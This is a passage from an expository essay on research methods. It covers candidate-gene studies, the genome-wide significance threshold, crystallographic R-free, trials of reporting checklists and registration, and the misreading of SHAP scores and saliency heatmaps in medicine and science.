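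Authors can fill in the form without doing the thinking. *Clinical Impact of NOTCH3 Variant Location After First Stroke in CADASIL* (2026), a study of an inherited disease of the brain's blood vessels, follows TARGET and includes a table that describes its target trial. The table gives the treatment as "Change the NOTCH3 mutation", which doctors cannot do, and lists the assignment as "Randomized" for both the imaginary trial and the observational study. The study then adjusts for age, smoking and other differences between patients, which randomization would have made less necessary. This looks a lot like Gigerenzer's null ritual, though one table doesn't show how common the problem is.

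A causal diagram, or directed acyclic graph, shows each variable as a point and each assumed cause as an arrow. Researchers can use the arrows to work out which variables to adjust for. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health papers from 1999 to 2017 that reported using one. Only 62% made a diagram available and 21% stated their estimand. None reported checking whether the diagram was compatible with the data.

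*Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 diagrams from four of the most prestigious medical journals. In 54% of cases, researchers adjusted for a different set of variables from the one their own diagram called for. Some left out confounders, usually because they lacked the data, and others adjusted for variables the diagram gave no reason to include. Deng and Du did not work out how much this changed the results. They could find the mismatches only because the researchers had published their diagrams. A paper that lists its adjustment variables without a diagram may be just as inconsistent, but readers would be unable to tell.

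## Standards that held: genetics, crystallography and tests of checklists

Sometimes a method's results become more dependable as it spreads to many new users. This happened with genetic association studies and protein crystallography. In both fields, several rules and tools changed within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from the history alone which change made the results more dependable. Researchers have also tested some rules directly, and the best-designed of those tests had a disappointing result.

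### Candidate genes for depression

In the 1990s it was expensive to read many places in a person's DNA, so researchers looking for genetic causes of depression ran candidate-gene studies, in which they picked one gene that seemed relevant and tested whether one version of it was more common among depressed people. They most often chose the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. It was a reasonable choice, since common antidepressants block this protein and laboratories could easily tell the gene's "short" and "long" versions apart.

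Early studies of the serotonin transporter gene were promising, but later ones disagreed with them. In the early 2000s Avshalom Caspi and colleagues suggested that the short version of the gene raises the risk of depression mainly in people who have been through stressful events. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. It also gave researchers many more hypotheses to test, because they could combine any gene with any kind of stress. By 2013 they had tested almost 200 genes for links with depression, and *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that few research groups agreed with each other.

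The studies were far too small. Among 103 studies of such gene–environment combinations from 2000 to 2009, the median sample was 345 people. Significant results appeared in 96% of first studies but only 27% of replication attempts. The failed attempts had larger samples than the successful ones.

Researchers had also overestimated how likely their candidates were to be right. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, explain why this matters with a formula for the odds that a significant finding is true:

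$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \frac{\text{power}}{\text{threshold}}$$

With 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, a significant result multiplies the odds that a gene matters by 16. Odds of 1 to 2 become 8 to 1. But a gene with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering ends up at about 1 to 62, so more than 98% of such findings would be false. Few candidate-gene studies had close to 80% power.

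In 2019 Border, Keller and their colleagues tested 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on how they measured depression. For 16 of the genes, they examined the most-studied variant, alone and in combination with trauma or poverty. One variant passed a significance threshold corrected for testing 16 variants. It was associated with a 1.7% difference in the severity of current symptoms, which would take more than 100,000 people to detect reliably. The team ran more than 120 such tests, so one false positive would be unsurprising. No combination with trauma or poverty passed. As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

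The team tested an objection from defenders of candidate genes, who had argued that large studies measure depression crudely and so miss real effects. In simulations, their sample almost always detected effects large enough for small studies to detect, even when a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma. Childhood trauma served as a positive control. It raised the odds of depression by 66% in the same data, so the measurements were good enough to pick up a known cause.

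Keller says in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) that geneticists had known for years that the candidate-gene approach was flawed, but researchers in other fields, including psychology, kept publishing such studies. Genetics abandoned the method, but the fields that adopted it have not entirely stopped using it. Jiang, Chen and Chen (2023), in *Candidate gene-environment interactions in substance abuse*, reviewed 44 candidate-gene studies of drug, alcohol or tobacco use to identify which genes matter. A 2026 review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, also covers candidate genes, but according to the review, any single common variant is unlikely to have a large, repeatable effect of this kind.

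### Where 5 in 100 million comes from

Genome-wide association studies (GWAS) replaced candidate-gene studies once cheap chips could read hundreds of thousands of variants at once. Researchers no longer had to guess which gene mattered, but testing so many variants created an enormous multiple comparisons problem. So they called a variant significant only if its p-value was below 5 in 100 million.

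This is a Bonferroni correction for a million tests, since 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000005. The genome contains more than a million variants, but people inherit neighboring variants together, so many of the tests are nearly duplicates. The International HapMap Consortium, which cataloged common variants, estimated that testing all of them in a 500,000-letter stretch of DNA amounts to 150 independent tests in people of European descent. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, and 6,000 × 150 = 900,000. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* gives the total as 900,000 to 1,000,000.

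An earlier calculation had reached the same threshold by assuming 100,000 genes, five variants in each and a test of both versions of every variant, which also makes a million tests. Humans turned out to have only about a fifth as many genes, so the earlier calculation produced a good answer partly by luck.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto checked the conventional threshold with a permutation test, like those used in brain imaging. They randomly labeled half of about 3,000 British people as patients, repeated this 10,000 times, and recorded the smallest p-value each time. After extrapolating to a chip that reads every variant, they found that a threshold of 7.2 in 100 million (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 8.9) would produce a false positive in 5% of studies. The conventional threshold is slightly stricter.

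The convention corrects for every common variant in the genome, including those that a particular chip doesn't read. If Dudbridge and Gusnanto had corrected only for the variants on their chip, their threshold would have been three times looser. The rule is hard to game because a researcher who tests fewer variants, or who tests a thousand and reports only ten, still has to meet the same threshold.

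A stricter significance threshold greatly improves the odds that a finding is real. Suppose ten out of a million independent regions really affect a disease, so the odds for any one region are about 1 to 100,000, and a study has 50% power. Under the formula for the odds, a significant finding has odds of 1 to 10,000 of being real at the usual 5% threshold, and 100 to 1 at a threshold of 5 in 100 million.

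### Replication and consortia

A low p-value can still come from a laboratory error or a difference in ancestry between patients and healthy people. In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), a working group convened by the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute set out what should count as a replication. A second study should measure the same trait in different people, and include enough of them to detect the effect. It should find an effect of similar size, in the same direction, for the same variant or one that people almost always inherit with it.

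Researchers had been ignoring these conditions, though they sound obvious. The working group describes a gene that one team linked to schizophrenia in Irish families. Other teams reported confirming the link elsewhere in Europe, but the studies linked the disease to different versions of the gene. The group also asked authors to report failed replications, verify important results with a second laboratory technique and make their data available. It wrote its checklist as a guide for authors, editors and referees, and leading journals came to expect a replication in any paper that announced a new association.

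Research teams had little choice but to pool their data in consortia. In a GWAS of about 480,000 people, the genetic variant most strongly associated with depression raised the odds by only 4.4%. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power would take about 34,100 people at the 5% threshold and about 172,000 at a threshold of 5 in 100 million. No single clinic has that many patients. Teams that might have published separate small studies therefore had a strong reason to share data and agree on methods.

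The results have held up well. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021), in *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, checked 6,289 variants in UK Biobank that had passed the threshold in earlier studies of nine traits. Of these, 5,343 (85%) passed the same strict threshold again with an effect in the same direction, though many are probably neighbors, so they represent fewer separate discoveries. In Parkinson's disease, *Novel Parkinson's Disease Genetic Risk Factors Within and Across European Populations* reports that 66 of 78 regions from an earlier study passed again and that most of the rest still showed some association.

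O'Sullivan and Ioannidis found a replication rate of 95% for measured traits such as blood pressure, but 58% for yes-or-no diagnoses. Asthma (56%) and eczema (53%) account for nearly all of that gap, since the rate for coronary artery disease was 94%. The lower rates may reflect imprecise diagnoses in medical records or too few patients in the second study, so the findings that failed to replicate weren't necessarily false.

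Palmer and Pe'er (2017) reached a less positive conclusion in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*. From a large catalog, they examined all 332 studies of measured traits that had attempted a replication. Most didn't report enough information to calculate how often replication should have succeeded. In the rest, it succeeded significantly less often than expected, partly because authors reported the maximum size of their replication sample even though many variants had data on fewer people.

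These two papers help separate the effects of the rules. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis applied the threshold themselves and counted every variant that passed it, whether or not the original authors had replicated it. A strict threshold and a large sample therefore seem to be enough to make most findings dependable. The demand for replication may have kept out some bad work, but authors often met it with reports that nobody could evaluate. The threshold and the sample size can't easily be credited separately, because a strict threshold is useless without large samples and would have produced no findings with 345 people.

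Reliable results don't guarantee reliable uses, however, as the mass-produced Mendelian randomization papers built on them show.

### Fitting a protein to its diffraction pattern

Crystallographers work out the shape of a protein by growing a crystal of it and passing X-rays through. The crystal scatters the X-rays into thousands of spots, called reflections. The brightness of each spot shows how strong the scattered wave was, but the detector can't record the wave's phase, meaning where its peaks and troughs fall, so crystallographers have to estimate the phase in some other way. From the brightnesses and phases, they can calculate a three-dimensional map of where the electrons are and build a model of the protein's atoms to fit the map.

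They then refine the model. Software calculates the reflections that the model would produce, compares them with the measured ones and moves the atoms slightly to improve the match. The R-factor measures the remaining disagreement:

$$R = \frac{\sum |F_{\text{observed}} - F_{\text{model}}|}{\sum F_{\text{observed}}}$$

Here $F$ is the strength of the wave behind each reflection. If three reflections have observed strengths of 100, 60 and 40, and the model gives 90, 66 and 44, then R is (10 + 6 + 4) / 200, or 0.10. A perfect model would score 0, and one with randomly placed atoms would score about 0.59.

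Refinement reduces this disagreement, so R normally falls whether or not the model is getting closer to the truth. A model of a large protein has thousands of adjustable numbers, and a crystallographer with blurry data can fit noise with them. In 1992 Axel Brünger proposed keeping some reflections out of refinement and calculating a separate R-factor from them, called R-free. The R-factor for the remaining reflections is called R-work. *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons*, which describes a widely used software package, puts the usual number of reflections kept out at about 2,000. If R-work falls while R-free rises, the model may have too many adjustable parts or the crystallographer may need to change the refinement strategy.

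The gap between the two scores roughly measures overfitting. *Deformable complex network for refining low-resolution X-ray structures* compared three refinement methods on 16 proteins with low-resolution data. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points with a new method and 7.3 with the conventional one.

R-free is easy to use because it needs no theory of how a particular model might be wrong, but it works only if the reflections really were set aside. *PDB_REDO* describes software that recalculates published structures and tests whether the data were plausibly held out. The program rejects a held-out set with fewer than 500 reflections. It treats R-free as biased if it is lower than the score on the reflections used for fitting, or if the gap between the two is much smaller than expected.

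Crystallographers disagree about how much of the improvement came from R-free. *Free kick instead of cross-validation in maximum-likelihood refinement of macromolecular crystal structures* points out that R-free arrived at almost the same time as better reference values for the lengths and angles of chemical bonds, published in 1991. Refinement software now keeps models close to these values, so the paper argues that overfitting can no longer distort a model severely, and that crystallographers would do better to use all their data. This is plausible for badly distorted bonds, but a model can have perfect bonds and still have part of the protein in the wrong place. Held-out data offer some protection against that error.

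### Deposition and the retractions of 2006

Biologists and drug designers use protein structures constantly, but few could refine one. They get them from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. Around 1990 journals began to require authors to deposit their models there, and since 2008 authors have also had to deposit the diffraction measurements, so anyone can recalculate how well a model fits them. The archive also produces a validation report for each structure, which shows on a colored scale how its R-free, bond geometry and other measures compare with those of other structures in the archive. Readers can use the report to spot a poor structure even if they don't know how to refine one.

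Researchers who do no crystallography experiments themselves rely on these checks. *A dataset of alternately located segments in protein crystal structures*, for example, took structures from the archive and discarded those whose R-free was too high for their resolution. The filter could run in bulk because R-free has the same meaning for every structure.

Serious errors could still get through. In December 2006 Geoffrey Chang and colleagues retracted three papers in *Science* on proteins in the cell membrane, and two papers in other journals contained the same error. A program written in the laboratory had swapped two columns of data, which reversed the estimated phases, so the team built their models into a mirror image of the correct map. The earliest paper had appeared in 2001, and other laboratories had spent years trying to reconcile their experiments with it. The error came to light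 when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published the structure of a related protein that looked very different.

R-free was routine by then. But these crystals gave blurry data, for which crystallographers expect a poor fit, and they had no rule for when a fit was too poor to accept. *Structural biology data archiving* recommends checking whether a model explains evidence that wasn't used to build it, including results from other kinds of experiment. This broader version of the R-free idea might have revealed the problem, because biochemists already had findings that conflicted with the published structures. But such a check is hard to automate and depends on someone taking the conflicting evidence seriously.

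We have less direct evidence that crystallography matured than that genetics did. R-free and validation reports make bad structures easier to find, but they don't measure how many published structures were seriously wrong before and after these checks were introduced.

### A randomized trial of a checklist

ARRIVE is a set of guidelines, published in 2010, on what to report about animal experiments. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but this had little effect on papers. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested whether a stronger demand would improve compliance. They randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2015 either to normal handling or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist, on which authors had to give the page where they covered each item. If no checklist arrived, the journal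 asked once more, but it never compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Trained reviewers, who didn't know which group a paper was in, scored each one on 38 items. No paper in either group reported all the relevant items. The median paper reported 37% of them without the checklist and 39% with it.

Only one item improved significantly, the description of how the animals were kept, such as their food and lighting. It rose from 52% to 74%. The items that protect against bias did much worse:

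| What the paper reported | Normal handling | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Whether animals were randomly assigned | 29% | 42% |
| Whether assessors were blinded | 19% | 19% |
| A sample size calculation | 4% | 8% |
| Which animals were excluded | 13% | 14% |

The checklist may have had a small general benefit. Scores were higher in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 items, mostly by a few points, but correcting for 38 comparisons makes small improvements hard to confirm. The checklist also added a median of three days to the time manuscripts spent in the editorial office. Hair and colleagues conclude that a "mandatory" checklist that nobody verifies has little or no effect.

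Authors were randomly assigned to get the request, so we can be confident that it caused any differences. The trial didn't test checklists that editors enforce. At ten *Nature* journals, authors had to complete a different checklist when they first revised their papers, and reporting improved more than at comparable journals. That comparison wasn't randomized, so other differences between the journals could explain some of the improvement.

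### Registered reports and registered trials

A registered report goes through peer review before the researchers collect any data. If reviewers approve the question and the methods, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

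If the two groups of studies were otherwise alike, more than nine in ten negative results in ordinary psychology would have to go unpublished or somehow become positive. But the groups probably differed, because authors choose the format and may prefer it for hypotheses they doubt, such as contested findings they want to replicate. Scheel and colleagues therefore call less publication bias and fewer false positives only a "plausible factor" in the difference. Still, the choice of hypotheses would have to differ greatly to account for a gap of 52 percentage points.

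Trial registration is a weaker rule, under which researchers publicly declare their main outcome in advance without any commitment from journals. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by an American government institute. There was a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

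The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their declared main outcome. Without registration, researchers might have presented that measure as the main outcome, and the success rate could have looked much as it did before 2000.

Since every trial changed status at the same date, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few of these explanations. For example, researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, so new drugs weren't being compared with stronger treatments. They couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, or that the institute's closer involvement made a difference. They say that their design can't establish cause.

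Another doubt is that, by the paper's own list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the public registry opened. Registration can't have influenced the design of those 18, although it could still have limited what they reported. Ten of the 25 came from four research projects, so the effective sample is smaller than 25.

### Who checks, and when

Rules that software or a public archive can enforce have worked better here than rules that rely on authors' statements. Any reader can compare a p-value with 5 in 100 million, and anyone can recalculate R-free from deposited data. An ARRIVE checklist records only what an author says about a paper, and STROBE-MR has the same weakness unless an editor checks it against the manuscript. The replication samples that Palmer and Pe’er examined had a similar problem, because authors reported the flattering number and few people could tell.

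This comparison is far from a controlled experiment. Geneticists and crystallographers adopted their rules partly because they already cared about the problem. A computer can also score the answers to their questions, whereas no program can decide whether a mouse is a sensible model of a human disease. Software can spread an error as easily as a safeguard, as happened with the default thresholds in fMRI packages.

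The timing of a rule may matter as much as who enforces it. Authors received the ARRIVE request after their experiments were over. They could still add a sentence about food and lighting, and many did, but it was too late to blind the assessors if nobody had done so. Crystallographers have to set reflections aside before they refine a model, and geneticists know the threshold before they see a p-value. Registered reports showed the largest gap, even though they rely on human reviewers and no special software. Those reviewers can ask for blinding or a bigger sample while the authors can still provide it, and the authors lose nothing by reporting that their hypothesis failed.

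## How feature attribution is used and misread outside machine learning

Scientists outside machine learning use feature attribution more than any other interpretability method, usually in the form of SHAP. Doctors use it to look for risk factors, geneticists to rank genes, and earth scientists to see which measurements influence a forecast. A SHAP score has an exact mathematical definition, but it measures something narrower than what many of these researchers want to know.

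### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of stroke for one patient, and its average prediction is 10%. SHAP divides the difference of 20 percentage points among the patient's features. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time, in random order, and noting how far the prediction moves at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the size of its step, averaged over every possible order:

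$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $d$ features, $S$ is a set of features already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the prediction based on those features alone. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Lloyd Shapley proved that only this rule has four attractive properties, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, set out. For example, the scores always add up to the total, and a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero. But the proof takes $v$ as given, and most models can't make a prediction with half their inputs missing. Someone has to decide how to fill in the absent features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,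 describe three common choices, the first two of which are the versions that Chen and colleagues compared:

- **Interventional:** draw the absent values from other people in the data, ignoring what is known about this person.
- **Observational:** draw values that are plausible given this person's known features.
- **Single reference:** use one fixed value, such as zero or the average.

The interventional choice can create impossible people, such as a six-year-old who has smoked for 40 years. The training data includes no one like that, so the model's prediction is close to arbitrary. The observational choice avoids this, but it needs a second model of how the features are related, which may also be wrong.

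According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the original SHAP paper used the observational definition, while the most popular software packages now use the interventional one. Two papers that both report "SHAP values" may therefore be estimating different quantities.

With 30 features there are more than a billion sets $S$, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample of those sets. For models built from decision trees, a faster algorithm gives exact values. To rank features across a whole dataset, researchers average the absolute size of each feature's scores. They had no established way to calculate a confidence interval for that average until Whitehouse and colleagues derived one in October 2026, so readers of older rankings generally can't tell whether the third feature's average is really higher than the fourth's.

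### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose a clinic measures blood glucose, $G$, to estimate the severity of a patient's diabetes, $Y$. The patients ate breakfast before the test, so the reading also reflects the carbohydrates they ate, $C$. For simplicity, let $Y$ and $C$ be independent standard normal variables, and let $G = Y + C$. The best model is then $G - C$, which recovers $Y$ exactly.

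What a patient ate for breakfast does not predict diabetes by itself. It improves a prediction based on a glucose reading only because it lets the model remove the part of the reading that came from the meal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

Take a patient with average severity ($Y = 0$) who ate a large breakfast ($C = 1$), so that $G = 1$. The model correctly predicts 0. To calculate the SHAP scores, we need the prediction for each set of revealed features:

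| Features revealed | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Breakfast only | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Breakfast comes first in half the orders and second in the other half, so its interventional score is ½(−1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = −1. Glucose gets +1. The observational scores are −0.25 for breakfast and +0.25 for glucose.

For any patient, the interventional scores in this model are $G$ for glucose and $-C$ for breakfast. Their average absolute sizes are 1.13 and 0.80, so breakfast gets 0.80 / 1.93, or 41%, of the total importance. The observational scores still give it 31%. A doctor who reads the ranking as a list of risk factors would conclude that breakfast matters almost as much as glucose, and that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

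*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) simulates a more realistic version, in which 15% of patients have diabetes and the glucose reading has some extra noise. The observational Shapley values again made a large breakfast look protective. In another simulation, a high body mass index appeared to lower the risk of diabetes, although the simulation was built so that a high index raises the risk. The cause is the same as in the symptom networks, where pain was linked with worry among tired people. Among patients with the same high glucose reading, those who ate a lot are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast already accounts for the reading.

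Martin and Haufe propose scoring each feature while setting the other features by intervention rather than just observing them. If someone could set a patient's glucose directly, the reading would no longer carry information about breakfast or diabetes, so the spurious link would vanish and breakfast would get a score of zero.

With this solution, the attributions may no longer add up to the prediction. For the patient above, glucose gets 0.25 and breakfast gets 0, but the prediction is 0. Researchers also have to know the causal diagram in advance and fit two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features. A geneticist studying 20,000 genes doesn't know the diagram and doesn't have the computing time to fit that many models.

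It is much easier to check whether each feature predicts the outcome by itself. Breakfast fails this test. But a feature that fails may still be part of the mechanism. For example, neither input of the XOR function predicts the output by itself, although the two together determine it.

### What researchers read into the scores

Sarpong and Commey say that three kinds of claim have appeared in published applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. The claim about one unit is wrong even as a description of the model. A patient with $C = 2$ gets a breakfast score of −2, but one more unit of breakfast, with the glucose reading held fixed, would lower the prediction by only 1. The claim that a feature caused the prediction is more defensible,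 since the interventional version describes what happens to the output when someone changes the inputs. It becomes a serious error when the reader concludes that the feature also caused the disease.

Papers that describe SHAP results as causal effects are easy to find. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* credits an earlier study with using SHAP to reveal a "non-linear dose-effect relationship" between heavy metals and coronary heart disease. A dose-effect relationship means that the amount of metal affects the heart, but a SHAP plot can show only how the model's output varies with measured metal levels. Those levels may be higher in people who are at risk for other reasons, such as smokers, who take in cadmium from tobacco.

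Guidance for clinicians can encourage this misreading. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* says that interpretability "can transform statistical predictions into clinical insights". One of its examples is a study of intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections. Sedative use was among the most influential predictors in that study, perhaps only because doctors sedate the sickest patients.

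The guidance also recommends confirming SHAP results with other methods, such as permutation importance, which measures how much worse the model gets when a feature's values are shuffled. But several methods can agree because they all describe the same model correctly, so this check wouldn't have helped the diabetes clinic. Shuffling breakfast adds half as much squared error as shuffling glucose, so breakfast would still get a third of the total importance.

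Researchers also read a high rank as biological importance. *Pangenomic and machine learning approaches to divergent pathogenic strategies*, a study of bacteria that infect birds, reports that a few genes or single-letter variants carried most of the predictive signal for drug resistance and virulence in SHAP analyses. It suggests that if this holds up in independent data, simpler models might pinpoint the ones "responsible". But bacteria inherit most of their genes together, so a gene that plays no part in resistance can still predict it well by marking a resistant family. The same gene could also predict resistance in independent data, because those data would contain the same families.

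Sometimes the top-ranked features are the ones used to define the disease. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from creatinine in the blood. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) found that 122 of 169 studies only detected or classified disease that was already present, and explanations of such models often highlighted creatinine and related measures. Breast cancer research has a similar problem with PAM50, a test that sorts tumors into subtypes by the activity of a fixed set of genes. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies that predicted these subtypes. All of them gave the model gene activity, and none reported removing the PAM50 genes or close substitutes. If those genes rank highest, the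 ranking reflects how the test assigns subtypes.

Correlated features make ranks unstable. If two columns of a dataset are identical, a model can rely on either one, or any mixture of the two, and make the same predictions for real patients. But the interventional version credits whichever column the model used, so retraining the model could move a gene from first place to last. *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma* gives a realistic case from liver surgery, where models often include both bilirubin and composite scores that contain it. Genes that switch on together cause the same problem.

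SHAP produces a complete set of scores even for a model that predicts poorly. According to the liver surgery review, models with many candidate predictors and few cases of liver failure can fit chance patterns. SHAP scores that faithfully explain such a model would reflect those patterns. In the kidney review, 136 of the 169 studies had no clearly identifiable independent test of the model, so readers can't rule out this problem in those studies.

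Software that explains feature attributions to non-experts won't always warn them when the model is poor. *CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) presents a package that turns SHAP values into sentences for non-experts, and tests it on five datasets, including one of 198 breast cancer patients on which the model had an AUC of 0.72. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.) By default the package selects between 10 and 20 important features, so it would list at least 10 even for a model trained on noise.

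### How often researchers check their explanations

Kim and colleagues also surveyed how biomedical researchers use SHAP. They searched PubMed for papers published in the first week of April 2024 and could read 33 of the 38 they found. Twenty-eight of the 33 showed the standard summary plot of ranked features. Among papers that showed only some of the features, 15% used a selection method to decide how many to show. Most of the others used a number such as 10 or 20 without giving a reason. One paper applied statistics to its SHAP values, but not to check them.

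Their package is meant to fix this by testing whether each feature's average score differs significantly from the next one's. But these tests compare scores from models that are already fitted, so with enough patients, any gap between two features becomes significant, even if retraining would change their order. Researchers could easily end up running these tests out of routine, as has happened with null hypothesis testing.

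*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026), the largest medical survey here, reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 193 (52%) reported some validation of their explanations, and only 65 (18%) shared their code. The next table compares the review with three others.

| Review | Field | Studies using explanations | Checks on the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
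| Fotopoulos and colleagues | Cancer imaging | 371 of 371 | 193 reported some validation, 10 of them with quantitative metrics |
| Pilodiya and colleagues | Breast cancer subtypes | 22 of 59 | 1 tested stability, fidelity or robustness |
| Suleiman and colleagues | Kidney disease | 16 of 169 | None had clinicians validate them comprehensively |
| Kim and colleagues | Biomedicine, one week | 33 of 33 | 1 applied statistics to SHAP values, but not as a check |

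Each review defined a check differently, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The 52% for cancer imaging is by far the most favorable figure, but it is probably too high, because Fotopoulos and colleagues left out studies that mentioned explainability only superficially, and the most common form of validation was asking experts or users. A radiologist can judge whether a heatmap looks sensible, but not whether it matches what the model computed. However, 74 studies used a mixture of methods, so more than 10 may have measured something.

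Code sharing varies more. About half of the studies in the breast cancer review provided code or software, even though almost none tested an explanation. Sharing code lets other people run the missing tests.

Computer scientists, who developed these methods, set a poor example for other fields by rarely testing explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 128 (0.7%) that included an evaluation with people. The search relied on keywords, so it will have missed some, and a paper that proves a theorem may not need human subjects. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, other fields would have adopted these methods with little evidence that people understand their output.

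None of these counts covers the earth sciences. Researchers there have studied the attribution methods themselves, as in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) and *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025). Correlated features are a pressing problem for them because neighboring points on a weather map have nearly the same temperature. But a methods paper doesn't show how many applied papers follow its advice, as the history of fMRI thresholds illustrates.

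Each of these surveys also covers only one point in time, so they show that checks are rare but not whether practice is getting better or worse.

### Heatmaps that follow edges

Researchers usually display attributions for images as a heatmap, or saliency map, that highlights the highest-scoring pixels. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether such a map depends on what the model learned. One replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and draws the map again. The other trains a model on images with shuffled labels and compares its map with the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't be evidence of anything the model learned. Sarpong and Commey note that guided backpropagation, an older method, fails. Testing a probe on a randomized BERT network follows the same logic.

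Passing these tests is a low bar, because a map can change when the weights are scrambled and still mislead about a trained model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a more demanding experiment with 4,800 photographs of cats and as many of dogs. They trained models under three conditions:

1. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue.
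2. The watermark appeared on half of each, so it was no clue at all.
3. No training image had a watermark.

Models from the first condition learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer distinguished dogs from cats. Heatmaps should therefore have highlighted the watermark far more for these models than for the others.

Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark under all three conditions. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance that area received, while the model's training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked a lot like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model.

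People use heatmaps to find out whether a model has learned a false clue, and a map that looks the same either way is useless for that purpose. Still, the heatmaps may not have been entirely wrong. Models trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test images had one (an AUC of 0.87, against 0.90 when none did), which suggests that watermarks affected their output. Models from the second condition may have used the watermark as a suppressor, to subtract it from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether the scores were positive or negative, and including the sign might have separated the conditions better.

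In a well-known success from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that a heatmap had exposed a model that recognized horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings and found that it highlighted the watermark whether or not the model relied on it. The horse model may well have relied on the watermark, but the heatmap alone was weak evidence that it did.

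The finding matters for medicine because 163 of the cancer imaging studies relied mainly on visualization. Tumors, chest tubes and metal markers often have sharp edges too. A radiologist may approve of a heatmap that highlights a tumor, even though an edge detector might have highlighted the same spot. Clark and colleagues tested photographs of pets, so someone should repeat the experiment with scans before assuming the effect is as large there.

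### A checklist for attributions

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5. They argue that much of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods compute different quantities. Their taxonomy sorts methods by five choices: how to treat absent features, what to compare the input with, what path to follow between the two, which nearby inputs to sample, and how to pass credit back through a network's layers. They then propose that every paper using these methods should report ten things:

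1. The model, its training data and the exact output that the scores explain
2. What counts as a feature, and any smoothing or rescaling of the scores for display
3. The baseline or reference data
4. How the method fills in absent features or chooses nearby inputs
5. The path or sampling scheme
6. Which mathematical properties the scores have
7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
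8. The result of a randomization test
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. The known failure modes that apply

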